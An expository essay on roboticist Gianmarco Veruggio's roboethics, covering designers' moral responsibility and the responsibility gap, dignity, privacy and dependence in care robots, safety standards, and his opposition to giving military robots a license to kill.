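# Gianmarco Veruggio on the responsibilities of robot designers, dual use and military robots

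## Why Veruggio places moral responsibility on the people who make robots

Gianmarco Veruggio is an Italian roboticist who in 2002 coined the word "roboethics" for the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. He holds that these people, not the robots, bear the moral responsibility for what robots do. He came to the subject through engineering. According to *The Pransky interview* (2017), he took a degree at Genoa University, then worked on fail-safe control systems and the automation of Italian railway stations. In 1984 he joined Italy's National Research Council (CNR) in Genoa, where he founded a robotics department and built machines for extreme environments. He led the first Italian underwater robotics campaigns in Antarctica in 1993, 1997 and 2001, and took an internet-controlled robot to the Arctic in 2002. He also founded the School of Robotics (Scuola di Robotica) in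 2000, an association that teaches young people and the wider public about robots.

The School organised the First International Symposium on Roboethics in January 2004, with partners from a Pisan engineering school and a theological institute in Rome. Philosophers, lawyers, anthropologists and roboticists met for two days at Alfred Nobel's former villa in Sanremo. EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, then funded a follow-up workshop in Genoa in early 2006, which produced the EURON Roboethics Roadmap, a survey of ethical problems in robotics. Veruggio (2006), who coordinated the *Roboethics Roadmap*, credited more than 50 contributors, so the document does not represent his views alone. The contributors looked about ten years ahead, which they thought was as far as they could foresee from the robotics of 2006. They declined to issue a declaration of principles because nobody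 had authorised them to.

### Starting before the shock

Veruggio (2005) argued for roboethics in *The Birth of Roboethics* by pointing to nuclear physics and genetic engineering, two fields whose researchers faced the ethics of their work only when dramatic events forced them to. In many countries, a shocked public then wanted the applications stopped or tightly controlled. The Roadmap added computer science to the list and noted that robotics had not yet had a dramatic case of its own. Roboticists therefore still had time, and Veruggio wanted them to develop the ethics of robotics alongside the robots.

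This argument is about timing and partly about self-protection, since outsiders may decide the future of a field that waits for a scandal before it acts. It doesn't show who should be held responsible when a robot does harm. Veruggio addressed that in a 2010 interview with Fiorella Operto, his colleague at the School of Robotics. In Veruggio and Operto, *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, he argues that the development of robots is driven by economic, political and social forces, which people can influence, and not by abstract laws of technical progress. In his view, a roboticist who stays out of the debate has still made a choice, one that favours the strongest, by which he means multinational corporations.

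The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui listened to the two days of debate at Sanremo and found three attitudes among the roboticists. Some took no interest in ethics. They regarded their work as strictly technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. Others cared about short-term questions, such as whether a robot respects social conventions or helps elderly people, and they judged "good" and "bad" by the values of their own culture. Cerqui cautioned that those are the present values of industrialised countries. A third group thought about the long term. They worried about the gap between rich and poor countries, and wondered whether the rich ones should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to the poor ones.

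Cerqui did not report how many people held each attitude, so her classification doesn't show how common each one was. IRI's *Roboethics*, a web page of a robotics institute in Barcelona, still applies the same scheme to researchers in general. Veruggio disagrees with people who call their work purely technical. He told his interviewer that roboticists should not let themselves be "relegated" to a technical role while others do the moral thinking.

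### The argument and its missing step

Veruggio never set his reasoning out as a formal proof, but the pieces are in the interview and in the slides of a talk on drones, Veruggio (2015), in *Roboetica*. Put together, they run like this:

1. A robot is a machine, a tool that is unaware of the choices its human creators made.
2. Only beings with reason and free will can have moral responsibility.
3. So the human creators bear the moral responsibility for the robot's actions, good or bad.

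Veruggio defends the claim that robots are tools mostly by correcting misconceptions about them. In the interview he defines a robot as an autonomous machine that gathers information about its surroundings and uses it to follow instructions, and adds that there is nothing romantic about it. He rejects what he calls the Pinocchio principle, the idea that if engineers copy human functions ever more perfectly, they will end up with a human being. He argues that a machine that displays an emotion is using emotional language to interact with people. It is the people who have feelings, including an urge to attribute feelings to the robot.

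Veruggio supports the claim about free will by quoting José María Galván, a professor of theology in Rome, who holds that free will transcends time and space and that no machine can imitate such an activity. Readers who don't share Galván's view need another reason to accept the claim. His view also implies that no robot could ever be responsible for anything, which goes further than what Veruggio says elsewhere.

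Veruggio's argument is also missing a step. Even if a robot can't be responsible for harm, it doesn't follow that a human is, since an avalanche can't be responsible either and nobody is to blame for it. Veruggio has to assume that whenever a robot does harm, some person is answerable for it. That assumption is natural enough for a hammer or a railway signal, which does what its maker or user had it do. The hardest question for his position is whether it holds for a machine that learns.

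### Three meanings of one phrase, and a star

Much of Veruggio's effort has gone into keeping apart things that people call by the same name. His 2015 slides separate them:

- **Roboethics** is human ethics applied to robotics. It covers dignity, the integrity of the person and fundamental rights, along with the social, psychological and legal questions that robots raise.
- **Robot ethics**, or machine ethics, is the code of conduct that designers build into a robot's control system so that it behaves acceptably.
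- **Robot's ethics** would be the morality of a hypothetical robot with a conscience, one that chose its own actions freely and with full understanding of their consequences.

A machine would be a moral agent only if it had an ethics of its own, in the last of these senses, and only then would it make sense to talk of its responsibilities or rights. Robot ethics doesn't make a machine a moral agent, because people write the code and take their standards for it from roboethics. Even a robot that behaves impeccably is carrying out other people's moral decisions. This is why Veruggio insists that roboethics is not an "ethical chip" in the hardware. He and the philosopher Keith Abney had set out the three meanings a few years before the slides, in a chapter for the collection *Robot Ethics*. The book's table of contents, published by Stanford CIS (2011), a centre for law and technology, lists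 their chapter as the epilogue.

Veruggio suggested marking the properties of artefacts with a star in everyday talk, so that humans have intelligence and robots have intelligence*. Mathematicians similarly put a hat or a tilde over a letter to separate an estimate or a measurement from the variable itself. The star is meant to prevent a faulty inference, which he illustrates with a dog: dogs have four legs, this thing has four legs, therefore this thing is a dog. Someone who hears that a robot "decides" or "knows" and concludes that it does this the way a person would is making the same mistake.

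Adding the star is a good habit, and Veruggio could have used it earlier. In 2005 he forecast that humanity would soon live alongside robots, which he called "the first alien intelligence" it had ever met, and he wrote "intelligence" without a star. The star also can't replace an argument, because it marks a difference that the writer already accepts. Someone who thinks machine intelligence might one day be real intelligence won't use it.

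Veruggio sets aside the question of robot rights for two reasons. The Roadmap's contributors thought it premature to discuss consciousness, free will or dignity in robots, because they expected none of these within the ten years they were considering. They therefore left out the question of whether robots are our slaves. Veruggio adds that we should secure human rights for every person on earth before anyone discusses the rights of robots. These are reasons to spend the time on something else, and they don't show that robots could never have rights. He suspects that colleagues who do take up the subject are moved by narcissism or by the fashion for playing philosopher.

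### Machines that surprise their makers

Veruggio accepts that designers do not control everything a robot does. In the Roadmap, he and his contributors wrote that robots learn from experience and from the effects of their own actions, and can therefore behave in ways their designers did not predict. He goes further in the Veruggio and Operto interview, saying that learning algorithms and the robot's autonomy in operation make it intrinsically impossible to forecast every decision with the necessary accuracy. He calls this a "window of unpredictability" and says it is well known in every application of robotics.

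That admission is the starting point of the best-known objection to views like his, which Matthias published in *The responsibility gap* in 2004, two years before the Roadmap. Ordinarily, Matthias says, we hold the operator responsible for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes what the machine will do. This practice assumes that a person is responsible for something only if they have control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do next, so neither has the control that responsibility requires.

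Matthias chose ordinary examples. In one, a lift in an office tower learns the building's traffic patterns by trial and error, and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer can argue that the lift had changed its own parameters in use. The mistake was also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. In another example, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child while galloping round the flat and injures him. Is the manufacturer responsible, or the parents who switched it on? Matthias thinks that in a growing class of such cases nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap. Society can either give up the machines, which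 he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

This is awkward for Veruggio's argument. Both men agree that the robot is not responsible and that its makers can't predict what it will do, so Veruggio can dispute only the condition about control.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots*, asking whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally count as a war crime. He considered the designers, the commanding officer and the machine itself. People often cite him together with Matthias, but the responsibility gap he describes is narrower. In *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, an interview in the same 2010 volume as Veruggio's, Sparrow compares a robot without consciousness or volition to a landmine. However sophisticated its computer, the responsibility lies with whoever placed it, ordered its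 placing or designed it. The gap would arise with a machine so autonomous that we wanted to say it made the decision itself, yet still too unlike us for blame or punishment to make sense. He compares that case to a child soldier, who is not fully responsible for a killing, though it seems wrong to hold the officer who was ordered to send him into battle responsible for the killing itself. Sparrow thought no military robot of the time was anywhere near that autonomous.

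Sparrow and Veruggio therefore agree about the machines of 2010. They disagree about a kind of robot that Veruggio's scheme leaves out. Veruggio's robots are either unaware tools or full moral agents with a conscience, and Sparrow's is somewhere in between. Matthias poses a harder problem for Veruggio, because the lift in his example is as unaware as any tool and there is still a responsibility gap.

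Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders raise a different challenge. *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006) summarised Floridi's position as one of four current views of what a robot is. On this view, an artificial agent can be a moral agent simply because it can perform good or evil actions. It needs no free will, mental states or responsibility, and Floridi calls this a "mind-less morality". In the same issue of the journal, Sullins (2006) argued in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* that a robot need not be a person to be a moral agent. He required, among other things, that it be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, and that we can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some disposition or "intention" to do good or harm.

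Floridi's view still allows Veruggio to hold humans responsible, because on that view an agent can act without being responsible. But it conflicts with Veruggio's equation of moral agency with responsibility, which his slides rely on when they reserve both for a robot with a conscience. Once we grant that a machine can do evil without being to blame, it also becomes easier to picture evil for which nobody is to blame, which is the responsibility gap Matthias describes.

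### What Veruggio can reply

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), two Italian colleagues whom Veruggio cites in his interview, gave the most direct reply to Matthias in *Learning robots and human responsibility*. They accept that makers cannot predict learning machines. One branch of learning theory can guarantee, for some problems, that a machine will very probably come very close to the right behaviour, but they point out that the rare departures may still be disastrous. They deny, however, that responsibility always requires control. We hold parents responsible for damage by a child they failed to look after, though no clear causal chain links them to the damage, and we treat pet owners in much the same way. Producers answer for harm to workers and consumers on the principle that whoever takes the profit also bears the costs. Marino and Tamburrini conclude that societies already have concepts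 for such cases and need only adapt them to robots.

This closes a gap in liability, but perhaps not the gap in moral responsibility, which is the one Veruggio needs to close. Matthias had treated moral and legal responsibility together. Marino and Tamburrini separate them, and concede that the lack of control does affect moral responsibility. They turn instead to liability, which concerns what damages a society will tolerate and who pays for them. A company may have done nothing wrong and still owe compensation to the child whom the robot dog knocked over. Veruggio claims that makers are morally responsible, and a rule about compensation doesn't establish that.

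Veruggio has a better answer to Matthias, though he never explicitly presents it as one. If the window of unpredictability is well known, then designers know before they release a learning robot that it will do things they can't foresee. They choose, with reason and free will, to release it among people. Several of his proposals fit this reading. He wants limits on the autonomy of robots in circumstances where they could harm people. The Roadmap recommends that operators be able to restrict a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee correct behaviour, and it calls for records of what robots do and a way to identify each one. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. But he calls that a different matter, and adds that there may have been no safer kind of system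 to choose.

Designers' earlier choice makes them responsible for taking the risk, which is a large part of what Veruggio wants. Whether they are also responsible for each thing the robot then does depends on the case. They probably are, or nearly so, if a robot dog learns new gaits in a home with small children. Matthias gives a harder example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmers deliberately tuned it to raise false alarms rather than miss a tumour. A patient who gets a false alarm is harmed, but the programmers chose as well as anyone could have, and blaming them for that diagnosis seems wrong. In this case, Veruggio's unqualified statement that creators are responsible for the robot's actions, good or bad, is too strong.

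Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for everything done in a military conflict. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous machines do. If such weapons ever come into use, Sparrow would hold the commander strictly liable, though he worries that this would punish officers for things they could not have foreseen or prevented. The blank check addresses that worry because the person who accepts it knows the terms. But it requires someone to agree, whereas Veruggio assigns responsibility to people because of the work they do, whether or not they accept it.

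Veruggio also uses the phrase "responsibility gap", but in a different sense from Matthias. In the interview, he uses it to mean that people who work with a robot come to feel that they share responsibility with it, and so disengage from the ethics of their work. This psychological effect could occur even if Matthias is wrong. It also suggests a practical reason for Veruggio to insist on human responsibility. If people tend to put part of the blame on the machine, it is useful to keep reminding them that the machine can't be responsible.

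### Which humans?

Veruggio holds humans responsible for robots, but his texts differ on which humans. His definition of roboethics names designers, manufacturers and users together. His 2015 slides put the moral responsibility on the robot's "human creators", which on a plain reading leaves out the user. In *La nascita della Roboetica*, an Italian version of his 2005 paper, he ends by asking whether the designer, the user or the robot will answer for the robot's actions, and he leaves the question unanswered there. In the 2010 interview he calls for a whole new set of laws with clear rules on liability, and in 2015 he still lists liability for a robot's misbehaviour or crimes as an open problem.

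Veruggio does assign some duties in advance. Designers, for instance, should make sure that others can trace how a robot reached its decisions. Marino and Tamburrini distinguish retrospective responsibility, for what has already happened, from prospective responsibility, for what people ought to do from now on. Nearly all the specific duties Veruggio describes are prospective. For responsibility after an accident, he offers nothing as definite as the old rule, which Matthias thought no longer worked for learning machines. Under that rule, the operator answers for a machine that works to specification and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't.

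Later writers have continued to discuss who is responsible for the harm robots cause. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* connects the question to punishment, since if no programmer, commander or machine is morally responsible for a harm, there is no one to punish for it. In *Roboethics*, Veruggio, Operto and Bekey (2016) reviewed nine years of debate for the second edition of the *Springer Handbook of Robotics*. The Barcelona institute that adopted Veruggio's three meanings of roboethics still leaves future laws to define who is responsible for what when a robot malfunctions, causes an accident or is used by a criminal.

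## Dignity, privacy and dependence in care and service robots

Most of the duties that Veruggio gives designers in advance come from one case, the robot personal assistant. In the 2010 interview (Veruggio and Operto), he uses the term for a wide range of service robots that work among people outside the factory. Some clean, while others look after elderly people, babies or disabled people, help students with homework, or provide entertainment.

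Veruggio credits his method to Tamburrini, Capurro and other scholars. They take a case and ask how risky and predictable the technology is. They compare the answers with values that Europeans already share, such as liberty, dignity and personal identity, and then with existing rules. For the personal assistant, Veruggio identifies dignity, privacy and the place of humans in the control hierarchy, which determines whether the human or the machine prevails when they share control.

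Veruggio bases the rule that no machine should harm a person on the right to dignity, and he concludes from that rule that robots must be dependable. He sees two threats. The first is that a robot may misjudge a situation, because its internal evaluation is unreliable or because it has learned something its designers didn't foresee. The second is that someone with bad intentions may take control of it. He therefore wants designers to make robots identifiable and their decisions traceable.

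This is a sound argument for reliable robots, but it hardly needs the concept of dignity, since a rule against injuring people would support the same conclusion. People who work in care usually mean more by dignity. They might ask whether a carer talks to a man of 85 as if he were five, or leaves the door open while washing him. A perfectly reliable robot could do both, and Veruggio doesn't discuss this. Operto comes closer in the same interview when she warns that designers who model facial expressions and body language often draw on stereotypes of gender, race and class, which she says they should try to avoid.

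Veruggio mentions privacy in the interview but doesn't develop the point, and his texts from 2006 describe the problem more fully. The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, which Veruggio (2006) coordinated, describes a future home robot that spreads through the whole house and perceives everything about the rooms and the people in them. That same year, Veruggio and Operto borrowed a question from computer ethics about what a person must reveal to others, under what conditions and with what safeguards. The question is harder in care than in most settings, because someone who depends on a robot to get out of the bath can't easily refuse its camera.

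The interview repeats a recommendation of the EU project ETHICBOTS that when humans and robots share control, humans should have the highest rank compatible with cost-benefit and risk analyses. Any robot that may justifiably override people should undergo a systematic ethical evaluation. The qualification about risk matters a good deal in care. For example, a man with dementia might tell his robot to unlock the front door at three o'clock on a January morning. A strict rule of human priority would require the robot to open it, whereas the ETHICBOTS recommendation would let it refuse, provided someone had examined that permission beforehand.

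The recommendation doesn't specify which human comes first: the man, his daughter or the company that runs the robot. Veruggio ties the human's rank to "non-instrumentalization", the principle that we shouldn't treat people as mere means, which suggests that the man comes first. A care home that let the robots' charging times decide when residents get up would violate the principle even if nobody was harmed.

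### Attachment to a machine that feels nothing

Veruggio puts psychological problems on "a different level", and a robot could cause them while working perfectly. He lists a general confusion between natural and artificial, technological addiction, and a lack of human relationships where personal connection is very important, as in the care of the elderly. He also fears that children could lose touch with the real world. The Roadmap adds problems of attachment, panic and a feeling of subordination towards robots. Veruggio had already warned in 2005 that addiction to robots "can be more dangerous and disrupting" than addiction to television, the internet and video games.

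He gave no reason for that comparison in 2005, but one can be pieced together from the Veruggio and Operto interview. He says people understand the world through emotional interaction, and long interaction can lead to attachment or boredom. Most machines are passive, which limits this emotional interaction. A robot that learns seems to act of its own accord, and people may read its behaviour as voluntary and emotional. It also has a body, which Veruggio thinks gives it more influence on the human mind than a virtual creature has. A robot therefore combines the activity of a video game character with the physical presence of a television set.

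In Veruggio's view, a robot only uses emotional language, so a person may become attached to it, but it can't become attached to them. For a child, the danger is partly false belief. The robot dog AIBO could whimper and play, and a small child who is still learning what a living thing is might wrongly conclude that it is alive. A lonely widow may know that her robot feels nothing and still prefer its company to an empty room. If the robot harms her, it is because people stop visiting and calling. Veruggio doesn't separate the two cases, but designers should, because a reminder that the robot is only a machine might help the child but not the widow.

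The Roadmap asks whether it is right for robots to express emotion and leaves the question open. Veruggio doesn't conclude that they should stop. In the interview, he mentions Paro, a robot that the Japanese roboticist Takanori Shibata designed for a kind of pet therapy, and robotic playmates that can help children with autism. He says the results depend very much on the culture and the people involved.

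Veruggio and his contributors also acknowledge that these robots have large benefits. The Roadmap predicts that assistive robots will help many people live more independently. Japan, with its ageing population, looks to humanoid robots to keep old people active without making them a burden to others. The contributors describe robot assistants for the elderly as always available and robot babysitters as patient and talkative. They think a robot toy could be a "friend" or "brother" to an only child, but they also list confusion between real and imaginary among the problems of such toys. The benefit and the harm probably come from the same property, so designers can't simply remove the harm. A companion that is always there and never loses patience comforts a lonely person, but also gives that person less reason to look for anyone else.

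### Design duties, and a second dose

The Roadmap's contributors wanted working groups in standards committees to study international rules for commercial robots. They proposed:

- a way for operators to limit a robot's autonomy;
- hardware and software keys against inappropriate or illegal use;
- a recorder like an aircraft's black box, which documents what the robot does;
- identification and serial numbers, as on cars;
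- encryption and passwords for sensitive data that the robot needs or collects.

For automated homes, they also called for monitoring the mental health of lonely people who live with such assistance, and they asked psychologists to watch the effects of robot toys on children. *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a conference paper published the same year under Veruggio's name alone, repeated the five technical proposals, so he endorsed them personally as well as on behalf of the group.

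A hypothetical accident shows what each measure could do. An 84-year-old woman lives alone with a robot that brings her blood-pressure tablets at eight every evening. One night it brings them again at eleven. She takes the second dose, faints on the way to the bathroom and breaks her hip.

An investigator would start with the recorder. It might show that the robot delivered the tablets at eight and then, at eleven, judged that she hadn't taken them. Over several weeks it had learned to look for an empty glass on the table, and this time she had put the glass in the sink. Nobody had tampered with the robot and no part had broken. The operator could have prevented the accident by limiting the robot's autonomy, letting it learn where she likes to sit but not when a dose is due. But someone would have had to foresee that medicines needed such a limit. The maker could then use the serial number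 to trace other robots with the same software before they repeat the mistake.

The recorder might instead show a command at 10:58 from a phone that nobody in the family owns. The keys should have blocked that command, so the investigator would know that they failed. Encryption would have kept the intruder from reading her prescriptions, but it wouldn't have prevented the second dose. If only the manufacturer can decrypt the record, the family has to rely on the manufacturer for the evidence against it. The Roadmap doesn't say who should have access.

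None of these devices would show why she took the tablets twice. Perhaps she had come to trust the robot's memory over her own, which would be a mild form of the "subordination" that worried the contributors. A nurse who talked to her every month might have noticed this, and might also have learned that a neighbour who used to check on her at ten had stopped coming once the robot arrived.

The black box also conflicts with privacy. To settle this case, it has to hold a record of what the woman did at home for weeks. Aircraft voice recorders overwrite themselves after some hours. A home robot could do the same, but it would then lose the record of how it learned about the glass. In the interview, Veruggio observes that cultures differ on where privacy ends and the traceability of actions begins, and he doesn't propose a boundary himself.

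### Forecasts without data

Veruggio offered no measurements of the psychological harms he described. He didn't say what would count as addiction to a robot, and the Roadmap's list of problems for automated homes includes addiction twice without a definition. His best defence is the precautionary principle, which he and Operto recommended to professionals in 2006. It holds that when an activity threatens human health, people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect. They added that precaution shouldn't paralyse science and technology. The principle justifies monitoring lonely people who live with robots, since monitoring is a modest burden and would produce the missing data, but it doesn't justify keeping emotional robots off the market.

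Two decades later, numbers on dependence are still hard to find. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most focus on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer deal with cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions. Sárosi concludes from the social and ethical studies that trust, perceived safety and data protection also affect safety. These factors might lead people to accept a robot, but they are little help in judging whether people can later do without it.

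Other researchers have focused on the ethics of care robots. *A Companion Robot Platform for Exploring Technical and Ethical Aspects* (Boi, Massa and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for exploring both aspects in elderly care, which might one day help someone study dependence. In *Considerazioni etiche sulle relazioni di cura mediate dai robot*, Salvini (2025) gives a philosophical analysis of the literature on social robots in care to clarify the ethics of using them.

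Concern has grown faster than evidence. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reported in July that industry experts and regulators wanted clear ethical boundaries for emotional companionship robots. They share Veruggio's worry, but their agreement isn't evidence that it is justified.

A direct test would be slow but simple. Researchers could give companion robots to some lonely people and not to others, count the hours each group spends with other people over a year, and then take the robots away and see how their owners cope. To compare robots with television and video games, they would need to take the same measurements for all three. Until someone does this, Veruggio's claim that robots could be worse is only a reasonable guess about a machine with a body.

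### What has entered the standards

There has been more progress on the technical duties. ISO 13482, the main safety standard for these robots, was first published in 2014. Its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft awaiting approval. The testing company Intertek already calls the updated standard "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*.

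Several of the Roadmap's proposals have counterparts in the draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment. Its clause on autonomous decisions and actions addresses the hazard in a fixed order: make the design inherently safe, add safeguards, inform the user, then verify and validate the result. The draft also provides for manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and for protection against unauthorised use. It adds a new clause on cybersecurity and data privacy and lists mental stress as a hazard. But its table of contents has no heading for a black box, attachment or dependence.

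The standard is voluntary but linked to European law. The ISO committee prepared the draft under a request from the European Commission, and annexes relate it to the essential requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 and Machinery Regulation of 2023. The duties that Veruggio's group proposed to standards committees in 2006 may therefore influence how manufacturers show that a home robot meets the requirements for sale in Europe.

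However, the draft leaves out much of what worried him. It deals primarily with human safety, and most of the hazards it lists are physical, such as batteries, noise, instability and collisions. It excludes robots that count as medical devices, which could include some care robots. It also excludes robot toys, so it would not cover a successor to AIBO or the problem of a child who can't tell whether the robot dog is alive.

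## Military robots and the license to kill

Veruggio could address much of the danger from care robots by asking for more reliable ones, since a care robot that injures someone has failed at its job, but an armed robot may kill someone while working exactly as its makers intended. Veruggio uses "license to kill" to mean permission for a robot to decide by itself to kill a human. Over ten years he moved from a short warning about robots in war to rejecting the license altogether.

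### From a warning to a refusal

In *The Birth of Roboethics* (2005), Veruggio wrote two sentences about military robots. He said that robots would dramatically change how people fight wars, and that war would be "far less costly" if nobody had to worry about human life. The Italian version, *La nascita della Roboetica*, adds that armies of robots might attack less advanced populations, with an enormous loss of life on their side.

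The 2006 Roadmap, which Veruggio coordinated, was friendlier to the technology. It covered intelligent weapons such as autonomous tanks, humanoid robot soldiers, and "superhumans", meaning soldiers with exoskeletons and artificial senses. The benefits it listed included unemotional behaviour, "potentially more ethical than humans", and fewer deaths in the army that has the robots. The problems included robots that can't cope with the complexity of a hostile setting and the difficulty of telling humans from robots. The contributors recommended public debate, critical thinking among scientists who do military research, and working groups on compliance with international regulations, but they didn't propose a limit on any weapon. Because the Roadmap was a joint work, its list of benefits is weak evidence of what Veruggio himself thought.

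Veruggio's own view is clearer in an April 2009 interview with the newspaper *La Stampa*, headlined "E se il robot ci spara?" ("What if the robot shoots us?"). According to a summary by Italy's Fondazione Bassetti, he explained that a learning robot measures its own performance and updates its strategies, and that networked robots could share their progress in real time. The critical point was the military use of such robots with "Lethal Power", which the summary equates with a license to kill. Although Veruggio described the network as a way to share improvements, it could spread a mistake about whom to shoot just as quickly.

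In the 2010 interview (Veruggio and Operto), Veruggio said that giving robots a license to kill was too serious a decision for any nation or community to make alone. He wanted an "R" chapter, for robots, added to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with guidelines for using robots in war. This request is weaker than the principle he states in the same interview, that only humans may decide the fate of other humans. If that principle is right, nations have no right to grant the license even when they act together. Guidelines could also regulate the license instead of forbidding it.

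In his 2015 Nexa talk, Veruggio said that before discussing "when, how, and where" a fully autonomous robot may kill a human, we should decide "IF" it may. He answered no on his next slide. He also showed material from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which non-governmental organisations had founded since the 2010 interview, and an appeal from more than 20 Nobel Peace laureates for a ban. He gave no argument for his answer on the slides, so his reasons have to come from the 2010 interview.

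### Four technical reasons and a moral one

In the 2010 interview, Veruggio separates technological issues from ethical ones. The first technological issue is the "window of unpredictability" in learning robots, which he thinks has dramatic implications in war. He says that no program is free of bugs, and that a bug is more serious in a robot people rely on to protect their lives than in a word processor. He adds that robots couldn't recognise what they saw as well as humans could, and that they would need this ability to tell a friend or bystander from a foe. An enemy could also hack a robot and turn it against its owners. Veruggio notes that military people had raised the problems of reliability and security themselves, since commanders want the most control over their own forces when information is poor and time is short.

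| Reason against the license | Would better machines remove it? |
|---|---|
| Robots can't tell friends or bystanders from foes | Yes, if they came to do it at least as well as soldiers |
| Software has bugs | Mostly, since soldiers make mistakes too and the robot needs only a lower rate |
| Learning makes behaviour unpredictable | Partly, for instance if engineers stop the learning before deployment |
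| Enemies can take control of the robot | Partly, because the attackers improve as well |
| Only humans may decide the fate of humans | No |

Machine recognition has improved greatly since 2010, which weakens the most concrete of these reasons but doesn't eliminate it, because a robot that recognises a person perfectly may still misread what the person is doing. Balistreri (2017), in *Robot killer. La rivoluzione robotica nella guerra e le questioni morali*, repeats an example from critics of such weapons, in which a robot mistakes a child playing on an abandoned tank for a soldier repairing it. But a better machine might avoid this mistake too, and anyone who opposes killer robots only because they make mistakes has to drop the objection once the robots make fewer than soldiers do.

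Veruggio's moral argument is that in civilised societies the decision to kill belongs to humans and never to automatic mechanisms, "as sophisticated as they might be", so improving the robots would not answer it. He supports this with the high value of human life and with his claim that only beings with reason and free will have moral responsibility. The second support is not enough by itself, because a bullet has no moral responsibility either, and nobody concludes that bullets must not kill. The best reading of his argument is probably that someone has to judge that a particular person may be killed, and that a tool can't make that judgement however well it sorts people into categories.

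### Approving a shot and approving every movement

Shortly after reserving decisions over life for humans, Veruggio seems to partly retract this. He cites the EU project ETHICBOTS for the view that ethics doesn't justify requiring humans to supervise and approve every robotic action beforehand. If humans needn't approve everything a robot does, it's unclear how only humans can decide who dies.

Veruggio's two statements cover different actions. Balistreri describes a sentry robot that South Korea uses in the demilitarised zone. It watches for intruders with an infrared camera and alerts a command centre, which decides whether to authorise it to fire. Nobody has to approve each turn of the camera, but a human decides whether the robot shoots, so this satisfies both statements. The robot is also designed with an automatic mode that, if switched on, would give it a license to kill, because it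 could then use force without human authorisation.

Defensive weapons are harder to classify. Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx identify threats such as incoming missiles and rockets, and respond automatically. Veruggio recognises the reason for this, saying that waiting for a human can delay a robot's response and increase the risk. He can allow automatic fire at a missile because it doesn't decide a person's fate, but he would have to object if the same weapon fired automatically at an aircraft with a pilot on board.

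His rule is therefore stricter than the laws of war in one respect. Those laws require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. Balistreri, following Sparrow, suggests that autonomous weapons could be acceptable under the sea or against air defences, where there are only military targets. But submarines and radar stations have crews, and Veruggio speaks of human beings, not just civilians, so a guarantee that no civilian is nearby wouldn't satisfy him.

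### Operators who stop noticing

Even when a human makes the decision, Veruggio worries about that person's state of mind. He says operators can disengage because they seem to share responsibility with a robot, and he also describes a "videogame syndrome", in which they perceive reality as if it were a video game. In the 2015 talk he applied this to the crews who flew drones over Afghanistan and Africa from bases near Las Vegas and in New Mexico. They saw the destruction only through the drone's cameras, and he said that for some of them the work was more like a game than like killing people.

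In *Roboetica*, an article for the magazine *Mondo Digitale* that shares its title with the talk, Veruggio and Operto (2015) add that a distant pilot can rely only on sensor data. When such a pilot fires on a gathering and causes unforeseen deaths, Veruggio and Operto find it very difficult to say whether the designer, the manufacturer, the seller or the pilot is responsible. This is a notable admission from Veruggio, because in this case a human pressed the button.

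He gives no measurements of the syndrome, and distance alone doesn't show that it occurs. A drone crew that watches a house for two days may see more of the people inside than a bomber crew ever did. Sparrow (2010) has a related worry about "riskless warfare", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Paul Kahn. This worry doesn't depend on what operators feel, because an operator who fully understood what he was doing would still be at no risk. Sparrow considers it the most important of at least 23 ethical issues he had counted in robotic weapons, and says that footage of drones in action looks a lot like "shooting fish in a barrel".

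Lack of risk also affects the people who start wars. Veruggio's slides pair the "push-button war" with "undeclared wars", in which the United States used drones against suspected terrorists in countries with which it was not officially at war. He thought this might violate international law, and warned that terrorists could use drones in the same way against any country. The *Mondo Digitale* article cites a count by the London-based Bureau of Investigative Journalism for Pakistan between June 2004 and September 2012: US drones killed between 2,562 and 3,325 people, of whom 474 to 881 were civilians. Veruggio's slides give an early 2013 estimate of about 7,500 American military drones. The United States fought in Pakistan for years without declaring war, as his 2005 warning would lead one to expect, but figures from one campaign don't prove that the absence of risk to pilots caused it.

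Officially, those drones fired only on human command, so a ban on giving robots a license to kill would have prevented none of these deaths. Veruggio's moral rule is therefore not enough without his concern about operators. Suppose a robot proposes 300 targets in a day and an officer approves them all, spending 20 seconds on each. The officer has made every decision, but only formally. More accurate robots could make this worse, because an officer who has never seen the machine make a mistake has little reason to look closely.

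In his slides, Veruggio quoted Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, on the need for "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but didn't define the phrase. A reasonable minimum would be that the officer has the time and information to refuse, and sometimes refuses.

### Arkin's case for the robot

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin holds that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He sat on the committee that organised the 2005 workshop where Veruggio presented *The Birth of Roboethics*, and Arkin's interview follows Veruggio's in the 2010 volume *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, edited by Dabringer.

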